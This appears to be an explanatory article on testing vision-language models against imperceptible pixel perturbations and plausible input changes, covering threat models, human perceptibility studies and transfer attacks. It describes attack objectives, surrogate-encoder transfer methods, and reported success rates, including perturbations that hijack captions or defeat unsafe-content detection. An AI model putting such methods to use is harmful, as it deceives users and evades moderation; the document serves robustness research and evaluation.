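# Imperceptible and plausible input changes as tests of vision-language model robustness

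## Two ways an input can change, and what a threat model specifies

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and a piece of text and returns either text or a score for how well the image and text match. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about a scene. A model is robust to a change in its input if it still answers correctly after the change. Researchers test robustness in two main ways. One is to compute a tiny change to the pixels that causes an error while the picture looks the same to a person. The other is to apply changes that users, cameras and ordinary scenes produce, such as a tilted photograph, a heavily compressed file or a reworded question. The conclusions either test can support depend on its threat model, which is security researchers' term for a statement, made beforehand, of which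 changes the model has to withstand and who or what makes them.

### One photograph, altered twice

A vision-language model is given a photograph of a street with a red bus in it and the question "What colour is the bus?" The image file stores three numbers for every pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Someone with access to the model changes every number up or down by no more than 8, so a red value of 200 can end up anywhere between 192 and 208. They use the model to work out, for each number, which direction would push the answer towards "green". The result is meant to look like the original, though it takes experiments to find out how reliably people miss a change of this size.

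Researchers write this limit as 8/255, but attacks can succeed within smaller limits. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) describes an attack that stays within 4/255 and still makes vision-language models misreport what an image shows. The attack needs access to the model's internal parameters, and it was not tested whether the altered images also fool other models or still work after re-encoding.

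If we rotate the original photograph by five degrees and ask "Which colour is the bus in this picture?", the correct answer is still red. The tilt is easy to see, and choosing it took no computation. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tests models with changes of this sort. Each test item has an image, a question and an answer. The paper applies one of a small family of transformations to the image, or rephrases or translates the question without changing its meaning. These are answer-preserving variations, and every model is run on every version. Adding a negation to the question ("Which vehicle is not red?") makes an answer-changing variation, where a model that repeats its old answer is wrong.

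The two alterations of the bus photograph cannot be distinguished by visibility alone. *RECAP* (2026) applies several generic degradations to test images, and describes JPEG compression at quality 70 as near-imperceptible and random noise at the strongest setting as clearly visible. Neither degradation is chosen by searching for the model's weak points. An 8/255 perturbation is chosen that way, though it may be as hard to notice as light compression.

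### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models that return text have two main parts, an image encoder and a language model. The encoder, a neural network, divides the picture into a grid of patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, its features. In the models that *RECAP* tests, the typical grid is 14 by 14, or 196 patches. A connecting layer then translates the features into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text, called tokens. In *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026), every prompt puts the image tokens before the question. The language model reads the whole sequence and writes its answer one token at a time.

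A vision-language model's output probabilities vary almost smoothly with the pixel values of the image. Someone who has the model's parameters can therefore calculate, for all pixel values at once, how a small change in each would raise or lower the probability of the word "green". Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot make similarly small changes to text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that this makes gradient-based methods, which rely on such calculations, less effective on language inputs. This is one reason why tests with imperceptible perturbations mostly alter the image and leave the question unchanged.

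Many image encoders descend from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map their inputs to points in the same space. It is trained to distinguish the *N* true pairings in a batch from the *N*² − *N* false ones, by raising the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) of each image with its own text and lowering it for the mismatches. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives over a billion mismatches per batch.

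The trained model can then sort pictures into categories that nobody labelled for it. It compares the image of the street with the texts "a red bus" and "a green bus" and picks the one with the higher score. Used this way, CLIP returns only scores. To get a model that writes answers, developers can take only the image encoder and connect it to a language model. The same encoder may then be used in many different products.

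### Goal, knowledge and allowed changes

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The goal defines what counts as an error. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong colour for the bus, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, here "green". The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that produce the intended error, so it depends on the goal. The rate for any wrong answer is a poor guide to the rate for one chosen answer.

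An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the model's parameters, to black-box access, where they can only submit inputs and read the outputs, possibly with a limit on the number of tries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs' principle. A defender may keep a replaceable key secret, but should not rely on a secret design. Access can fall between white-box and black-box when systems share an encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the vision encoder, and points out that an attacker could prepare images on a public model and use them against any system built on the same encoder. Researchers have to measure how often such images work against those other systems.

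The allowed changes are the part of the threat model on which the two kinds of test differ most. For imperceptible perturbations the usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, on the maximum norm. If δ is the list of changes to all the numbers in the image, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

An L∞ limit, ε, restricts only the largest change to any single number in the image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and at ε = 8/255 each can move by up to eight steps in either direction. Most can therefore take 17 possible values. Although each number can change only slightly, the count of permitted images has about 185,000 digits.

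It also matches human vision poorly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image shifted sideways by one pixel. A person would hardly notice, but wherever a dark edge meets a light background, the pixel values change by far more than any small budget permits. The five-degree rotation of the bus photograph lies outside the budget for the same reason. A threat model that covers the rotation has to define the allowed changes another way, for instance as all rotations up to ten degrees plus a stated list of rewordings. It may also name a careless photographer instead of an attacker as the source of the changes.

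### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Once the allowed changes are fixed, there are two natural ways to score a model on them. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DynaMath*, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, defined both for vision-language models. Take *N* questions with *M* variants each, and let *c*<sub>i</sub> be the number of variants of question *i* that the model answers correctly. Then

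$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_N}{N M}, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } c_i = M}{N}.$$

Average-case accuracy gives credit for every correct variant. Worst-case accuracy gives credit for a question only if all *M* variants are correct.

Average and worst-case accuracy can differ widely, even for a model that seems reliable. Suppose a model answers each of ten variants correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that it answers all ten correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty variants the chance is 36%, and with a hundred it is below 1%. Adding a variant can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so two worst-case figures are comparable only if they use the same set of changes.

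Real errors are seldom independent. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) uses 606 science and mathematics problem templates, with ten variants of each that differ in numbers, shapes or colours. On the English mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an average accuracy of 90.3% and a worst-case accuracy, the share of problems it got right in all ten versions, of 72.4%. If its errors had been independent, the worst-case figure would have been only about 36%. Instead, the model got most problems right in every version and failed repeatedly on others. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, had an average accuracy of 31.7% and a worst-case accuracy of 5.0%. The variants usually change the correct answer along with the problem, so the scores measure whether a way of solving a problem works across versions, not whether a model gives the same answer when a photograph is rotated.

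A model can also fail a variant by chance, because many models answer the same question differently when asked twice. Zou and colleagues checked for this by repeating questions. One problem showed the graph of a V-shaped function and asked whether it was differentiable at zero. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, got one version right on every repetition but gave the same wrong answer to another about 90% of the time, so chance explains little of that failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) counts both chance errors and consistent ones against a model. Its benchmark has 544 text and image questions that are easy for people. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated runs and on close variants of a question, the average was 85.8%.

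With ten variants a researcher can simply try them all. With a pixel budget nobody can, and the worst case becomes a search problem. Carlini and colleagues write the quantity of interest as an expected worst-case loss, which for the maximum norm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right],$$

where *x* is the original input, *y* the correct answer, *f* the model, and *L* a loss that grows as the output gets worse. In practice a program looks for a bad *x*′ and reports the worst one it finds. A search that finds an error has proved that the error exists. A search that comes back empty may only have been a poor search, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy. This has been an expensive lesson for the field. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker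 than first reported.

### What real attackers need

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton asked which of these tests resembled anything a real attacker would do. They sorted attackers by the inputs each is free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
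| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that a person would take for a real one | A disguise that has to get past a face-recognition camera and human guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required content or function | Spam in image form; malware that still has to run |
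| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone protected by face recognition |

In the first two rows, but not the others, the attacker is assumed to be given a particular starting image. A spammer composes the advertisement from scratch. The pirate starts with a particular boxing match but does not need to hide the changes, because customers want to see the match and will put up with odd cropping or a film of a television screen. Pirates were already using these tricks against real filters.

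For the top row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and could not find a convincing one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since it may give them deniability or more time before anyone notices. But an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change can make a noticeable one or start from a different image. The search was done in 2018, so it does not settle whether systems deployed since then include a convincing case.

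They also examined the examples other researchers had used as motivation. The best known is a stop sign with tiny alterations that a self-driving car misreads. Someone who wants the car to miss the sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway. They described a similarly simple "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until one fails. Many defences against small perturbations raised the error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

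One well-regarded defence for recognising handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within its pixel budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and altered only the background around each digit, which reduced accuracy to zero even though a person could still read the digits easily. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also worked, with a median of six tries and no access to the model. A defence can therefore withstand changes within its budget and still have no resistance to visible changes that leave the content intact. Digits on a plain background are an easy case for the attacker, though, so this result alone does not establish the same for photographs.

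Ian Goodfellow co-authored the paper but partly dissented in it. His co-authors treated a higher error rate on ordinary test images as a loss of security, but he replied that such images need not resemble the conditions a system meets in use. For security, it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between many models, and errors from small perturbations can be all three. Still, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial examples", preferred to define them as inputs that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the change is small or imperceptible.

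### The case for a precise toy problem

Goodfellow also co-wrote the guide by Carlini and colleagues, which appeared seven months later and gives the fullest reply. They concede that the small-perturbation threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They defend its use on the grounds that a precise threat model helps research of any kind, including research that is not concerned with an attacker.

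One reason to specify a threat model is that it makes a robustness claim falsifiable. No experiment can test the claim "This model is robust," because every model fails under some change. If the bus in an image is painted green, for example, the answer "red" becomes wrong. But a single counterexample would refute the claim "This model answers correctly under every change within 8/255." Breaking the model with a rotation is informative but doesn't refute that claim, because the rotation falls outside the limit.

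The other part concerns rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly be unable to tell the system from one that never fails. An adversary who searches for the failure might find it quickly. If a strong and determined search finds nothing, that is good evidence that failures will not occur by chance either. The attacker here is a way to measure the system, so the argument holds whether or not such an attacker exists. The evidence still covers only the changes that the search was allowed to make, so a thorough search within 8/255 provides no evidence about how the system handles fog.

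Carlini and colleagues add that a model that resists small perturbations may not resist realistic threats, but one that is vulnerable to small perturbations is "almost certainly" vulnerable to realistic threats too. Six years later, Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness within a pixel budget necessary but not sufficient, and say the budget lets researchers compare methods numerically. They also report that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

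The claim that a model must withstand small perturbations to be robust is sound for some threat models and doubtful for others. An attacker with white-box access who may make any change that preserves the content can also make any such change within a small perturbation budget, so a model that fails within that budget also fails under the wider threat model. But a threat model limited to tilted photographs, with rotations of up to ten degrees, does not include these computed perturbations. A model could fail on every image at a budget of 8/255 and still handle every tilt correctly. Only measurements can show whether the two weaknesses occur together in practice.

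### Accidents and deliberate choices

A plausible change to an image can be accidental or malicious. A tilt can come from an unsteady hand or from a seller who has noticed that tilted pictures get past a marketplace's filter. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) groups test images of several origins as natural adversarial scenarios. Some carry misleading text of the kind an attacker might add. Others are confusing pictures chosen because every model in a filtering group gave the correct label a probability below 15%. For a third set, a program searched for scene descriptions, such as green dogs in clothes on a foggy day, that cause as many classification errors as possible. Nobody altered the confusing pictures, but they are not a random sample of the photographs people take, so a low score on them does not give the error rate an ordinary user would encounter.

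The relevant measure of accuracy also depends on who makes the change. When an unsteady hand tilts the camera, it is the average accuracy over tilts, weighted by how often each occurs in practice. The seller, however, can keep trying and needs only one success. If the filter catches each altered version 95% of the time, independently, ten attempts get at least one picture through about 40% of the time.

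## Experiments on what human viewers notice

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that most work on adversarial examples has assumed that viewers cannot tell the altered image from the original. Results from studies that tested this assumption vary widely. At a perturbation size of 8/255, participants recognised over 80% of the altered images in one experiment and 27% in another.

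### Detection at each budget

The higher figure comes from Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 50 pictures of birds to judge one at a time. The pictures came from ten photographs, each in five versions: the original, and copies perturbed at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 in the maximum norm. The perturbations targeted image classifiers, not vision-language models. Participants first saw examples at 8/255 and 1/255 beside clean images, so they knew what to look for. They almost always missed the changes at 1/255 and did poorly at 2/255, but they recognised most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and 8/255.

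A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that people call altered. Four in five of the bird pictures were altered, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have caught every alteration and been right on 80% of the pictures. People almost always missed the changes at 1/255, so few participants can have answered this way. The originals look nearly the same as the 1/255 copies, so false alarms on them were probably rare too.

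The lower figure comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), whose perturbations do target vision-language models. Ten groups of participants sorted 50 images, half of them altered. At 8/255 they recognised 27.4% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean ones. At 16/255 the figures were 42% and 2%. Participants missed most of the altered images at both levels, but their average accuracy across altered and clean images was about 60% at 8/255 and 70% at 16/255, better than the 50% expected from guessing.

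In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied systems that locate people's joints in photographs. An extended version added a viewing test in which 36 people rated 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered copy on the right. A rating of 1 meant no visible difference, 2 a visible difference that was not annoying, and 3 an annoying one. The budgets again used the maximum norm.

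An average rating gives only upper and lower limits on how many people saw a difference. If the average is 1.96, between 48% and 96% of the ratings were 2 or 3. The last column of the table gives these limits for each budget.

| Budget | Bird pictures recognised as altered | Average rating of image pairs | Ratings that reported a visible difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost none | 1.14 | 7% to 14% |
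| 2/255 | Few | 1.15 | 8% to 15% |
| 4/255 | Over half | 1.44 | 22% to 44% |
| 8/255 | Over 80% | 1.96 | 48% to 96% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 2.54 | 77% to 100% |
| 32/255 | Not tested | 2.86 | 93% to 100% |

Shah and colleagues assumed instead that ratings follow a bell curve, and estimated a 1% chance that a viewer would notice a change at 1/255. Their average rating implies at least 7%. Some of the reported changes may be false alarms, but the study could not check this because it included no identical pairs.

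In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) computed perturbations to change the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, then tested whether people could see them. Viewers saw two images for a tenth of a second each, with a short grey gap between them, and said whether the two were identical. They were right 51% of the time. Half the trials used identical images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a score of 51% means that viewers could barely tell the images apart, not that they caught half of the changes. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because viewers were right 97.4% of the time when the two images were obviously different.

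This study also measured size differently. It used the Euclidean norm,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2},$$

with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation that viewers missed had size 1. Turning a single black pixel white already has size 1.73. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of size 1 moves each number by about two-thirds of one step out of 255. A perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean size of about 12, so the 51% provides no support for calling 8/255 imperceptible.

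### Why one budget gives different results

The experiments that produced 80% and 27% used different pictures, attacks and instructions, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these. Other comparisons show that the attack method affects how noticeable the changes are. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. They were told that exactly half the images were altered, although all of them were, and each person picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images and 30% of the M-Attack images. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these percentages show how noticeable the attacks were relative to each other, not how often people would detect them.

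The average change, which the budget does not fix, explains part of the difference. At 16/255, M-Attack changed pixel values by about 8 steps on average and AnyAttack by about 14. But a third attack, SSA-CWA, changed them by about 15 steps, and participants picked only 54% of its images. The pattern of the changes must therefore matter as well as their size.

Image content matters too, because faint noise shows up against a clear sky and disappears in gravel or leaves. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that alters only a small patch of the image, with a location and pattern chosen to be hard to see. When 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones, they identified 4.2% of these patches, against 94.5% for a standard patch attack. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that viewers did no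 better than chance on photographs of faces at 4/255, a budget at which viewers recognised most of the altered bird pictures. The attacks also differed, so image content alone may not explain the gap.

Viewing conditions can change the result for the same image file. People who see a picture for a tenth of a second have no time to search it for noise. Side-by-side viewing lets people check the same spot in both images, and participants in the bird study could make a similar comparison from memory because the series included five versions of each photograph. When an image is small or far away, the eye blends neighbouring pixels, so a perturbation that brightens one pixel and darkens the next partly cancels out. Enlarging the image makes the perturbation easier to see. The participants also knew that some images were altered. Someone scrolling through photographs would probably notice less,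 because they have no such warning and usually no original to compare with.

No simple formula for image distance fully accounts for what viewers notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several formulas with people's just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes they could detect. Pixel norms, structural similarity (which compares local patterns of light and dark), and distances between a neural network's internal features all failed to match people's judgements. The best formula, a pixel norm that cubes each change before adding them up, still left a lot of variation unexplained.

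A small budget excludes the one-pixel shift, which people can barely see. It can also admit changes that alter what people see, such as the removal of an important edge, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids calling its perturbations of 8/255 to 32/255 imperceptible. That seems right for any test that sets a budget without asking viewers, because the budget is only a proxy for visibility. It is a rough proxy at 8/255, where whether viewers notice a change depends on the attack and the picture.

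### Small perturbations can bias people's choices

People may respond to a perturbation even if they would still name the object correctly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether perturbations that push neural networks towards a wrong class also push people towards it. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each image for about 65 milliseconds and chose between its true class and the class that the perturbation favoured. They made more errors on perturbed images than on control images. But the budget was 32/255, large enough that the perturbation might have covered up important parts of the picture.

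Three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 in the maximum norm and had no limit on viewing time. In each trial, participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them based on the object alone.

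One experiment used two versions of a picture of, for example, a cat. One was perturbed to look more cat-like to the networks and the other less. People might pass this test by choosing the sharper image, so the next experiment perturbed a picture of something else towards "cat". For the other version, the researchers flipped the same perturbation from left to right before adding it to the picture. Flipping keeps the largest change, the average change and the texture of the noise, but it breaks the match between each pixel and its change, which the network's error depends on. People responding only to the amount of noise should choose each version equally often.

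The control has a weakness, because two perturbations with the same statistics may not be equally visible once added to a picture. In a separate check, people did find the unflipped versions more distorted, although their choices in the main experiment did not appear to depend on this. The last of the three experiments avoided this problem by perturbing one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People judged which version looked more cat-like in some blocks and more truck-like in others, and their answers shifted with the question. A general preference for the cleaner or noisier image cannot produce that shift. However, this design made the task strange, since people had to decide, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

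In all three experiments, people chose the predicted image more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals). This margin grew with the perturbation budget. With a budget of 2/255 in the cat-or-truck design, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, while a network not used to compute the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time.

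The bias is reliable but tiny. When people had to name the object, they made few errors even with perturbations of 16/255, so the perturbations had not changed the correct answer to an ordinary question about the image. Veerabadran and colleagues designed their perturbations to still work after rotation, shifting and rescaling, so that they would be effective on different screens. Perturbations without that property might affect people less.

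### Do people and networks agree?

Psychologists had already debated whether people can recognize the objects that networks report in adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019) used mostly abstract patterns and static that networks confidently label as objects, and asked people to guess the labels. In one experiment with 48 images and 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance.

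Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that this figure greatly overstated the agreement. A participant who matched the network on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing, and so did half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. The average actual participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance.

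They then tested whether people were guessing from superficial features. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network called a volcano. When the other three options were random labels, people agreed with the network on 49.8% of such images, compared with 25% by chance. When the other options also fitted what was visible, such as a lighter or a table lamp for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. On newly made images resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance.

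These results are compatible with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found three years later, because Dujmović and colleagues tested patterns and static rather than photographs with small perturbations. In the later study's cat-or-truck experiment, both versions had the same overall colours and shapes, so guessing from those features could not explain the bias. People seem to share a little of the networks' sensitivity, but far too little to predict which images will fool a network.

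### What people need to check in plausible variations

For plausible changes, people need to judge whether the altered input looks like something a user or camera could have produced, and whether the stated answer is still right. Asking whether they notice the change is the wrong test, because a plausible change may be easy to see.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for testing whether people notice that an image has been modified. It covers attacks that recolour parts of an image or redraw it with an image generator, with no set limit on how much the pixels change. Participants first pass a colour-vision test and a comprehension test. They then rate 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six attention checks along the way.

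The analysis uses an equivalence test, which requires the researcher to show that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.2 points. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary test would not show this, because the study may just have had too few participants to detect one.

In a study with 346 participants, people noticed the changes made by all six attacks tested, although earlier work had presented such attacks as imperceptible. Even for the attack that came closest to fooling people, the average realism rating was 0.59 for real images and −0.52 for altered ones. Automatic checks were a poor substitute for human judgment. A common type of realism score ranked the attack whose images people rated least real as the best, and GPT-4o flagged only 29% of the images from the attack that came closest to fooling people.

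Researchers applying this procedure to plausible variations would need to choose the comparison images carefully. Fazlija and colleagues compare altered images with the collection they came from, so that flaws common in that collection do not count against the altered images. A tilted or heavily compressed photograph should be compared with photographs that users actually send, since many of those are also tilted or compressed. The equivalent check for a reworded question is whether people would ask it that way.

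A realistic image can still be paired with a wrong expected answer, so checking that it looks real is not enough. One of the six attacks produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. The safest check is to have people answer the question without seeing the original input or the expected answer, and to let them say that it can't be answered. In the bus photograph, a five-degree tilt leaves the colour obvious, but a strong blur could make the route number unreadable. The negated question "Which vehicle is not red?" has no correct answer if the red bus is the only vehicle, and several if three grey cars are parked behind it.

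Wrong reference answers distort worst-case accuracy the most. If 2% of variants independently have a wrong reference answer and each question has ten variants, about 18% of questions contain at least one faulty variant, and a model that always answers correctly would score only about 82%. A researcher who checks 300 randomly chosen variants and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty. Even at a 1% fault rate, nearly one question in ten would contain a faulty variant.

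## Tests with small perturbations computed to cause errors

For an image *x*, a question *q* and the correct answer *y*, an untargeted test is a search for the change δ that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\,y\big).$$

Here *f* is the model, *L* the loss and ε the budget. In a targeted test, the tester chooses an answer *t*, such as "green" for the red bus, and looks for the change that brings the model's answer closest to it:

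$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta,\,q),\,t\big).$$

Targeted errors, where the attacker chooses the wrong output, are harder to cause than untargeted ones. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports tests of both on four small open models, with white-box access and 1,000 photographs. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. In the untargeted test, the models gave 93.0% to 99.8% of the altered photographs a description with a different meaning. The targeted test tried to make each model describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. Success ranged from 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision.

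The 2% success rate is weak evidence that Phi-3.5-Vision resists targeted changes. Every image within a budget of 0.05 is also within a budget of 0.20, so a perfect search would do at least as well with the larger budget. Success on Phi-3.5-Vision was only 1.6% at 0.20, so the search probably failed to use the larger budget. The model is also sensitive to small changes, since 93% of the untargeted attempts succeeded.

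### Perturbations computed on one model and tried on another

Outsiders usually have only black-box access to commercial models. They can adjust an image based on the model's replies, or they can run a transfer test. In a transfer test, they compute the perturbation on a surrogate (a model with public parameters) and submit the resulting image to the model under test. For vision-language models, the surrogates are usually open image encoders such as CLIP.

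Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, write the search for a targeted transfer test in this form:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} D\big(g_m(x+\delta),\,g_m(x_t)\big).$$

The tester picks a target image *x*<sub>t</sub>, for example a photograph of sheep. The functions *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>M</sub> are the surrogate encoders, and *D* measures how far apart two sets of features are. A successful perturbation gives the bus photograph nearly the same features as the sheep photograph. The formula doesn't include the tested model or any question, so the test works only if the tested model processes the altered image much as the surrogates do. Using several surrogates makes it less likely that the perturbation depends on a peculiarity of one of them.

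A high success rate on the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbations, does not reliably predict a high success rate on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations of up to 16/255 on one image classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on others. A basic method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but fooled ViT, a classifier with a different design, on only 7.5%. A later method, GRA, fooled ResNet-50 on 97.5% and ViT on 46.3%.

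Researchers were using both approaches on vision-language models by 2023. Schlarmann and Hein (2023) used white-box access to compute perturbations through entire models such as OpenFlamingo. According to *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), changes as small as 1/255 were enough to redirect captions to web addresses of the attacker's choice. Zhao and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on CLIP and a similar model, BLIP, and transferred them to other vision-language models. Their method works less well on newer models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) ran several versions of it on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded on between 0% and 4% of images.

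### Success rates on commercial models

Newer transfer methods do much better. Nie, Zhang and colleagues reported results for 24 models in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September 2026). They used 1,000 source images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and 1,000 target images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They computed the perturbations on three open CLIP encoders, without querying the tested models. Each tested model then described both the altered source image and the target image. A language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. In one example, the models described an altered photograph of an ostrich as people riding an elephant.

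At 16/255, the success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It averaged 77.1% on ten recent commercial models and 81.7% on fourteen other widely used ones. Rates ranged from 49.2% on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 to 95.5% on the older open model LLaVA v1.6. Computing each image took about four minutes on a consumer graphics card. Chance matches between descriptions cannot explain these rates, because the weakest method in the same comparison scored 0.6% on the ten commercial models.

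The perturbations also disrupted answers to specific questions. Nie and colleagues took 300 source images from VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and altered them to resemble 300 target images. The average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The accuracy measure compares a model's wording with people's answers, so some of the errors on unaltered images may be differences in phrasing. A control with random noise of the same size would separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of poorer picture quality.

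In another test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had to decide whether images contained unsafe content, such as violence. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before they were altered and 9.1% afterward, while Claude Opus 4.8 detected 65.7% before and 1.0% afterward. Both are general-purpose models, so these results do not measure how often any platform's own moderation filter would fail.

Two studies give no reason to rely on reasoning before answering as protection against these perturbations. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that attack success did not consistently fall as effort rose. On GPT-5.5, the attack success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, using their own method on 100 image pairs, succeeded on 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its normal mode and 60% with extended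 reasoning. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the results also do not establish that reasoning makes models more vulnerable.

Jia and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, with 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255. Their method succeeded on 56% to 61% of images with three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. It averaged 66.7%, compared with 41.7% and 45.2% for two strong earlier methods. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on which the same method had succeeded for 69.6% and 82.2% of images. The newer Google model was slightly easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the rate had been 77.6%.

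Ordinary image processing only partly protected models against the perturbations. When Jia and colleagues tested six commercial models with 100 image pairs, their attack succeeded on 85.5% of unprocessed images. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered this to 80.3%, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. An attacker who knew about the filter could allow for it when computing the perturbation, so these figures may overstate the protection.

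### A low success rate can mean a weak test

AnyAttack, a method published in 2025, succeeded on only 2.1% of images when Nie and colleagues ran it on the ten commercial models. Their own method reached 77.1% with the same images, budget and judge. A tester using only AnyAttack would have concluded that these models were almost immune. AnyAttack's low success rate was not due to subtler changes, since viewers in the earlier comparison of four attacks at 16/255 picked its images as altered more often than those of any other attack.

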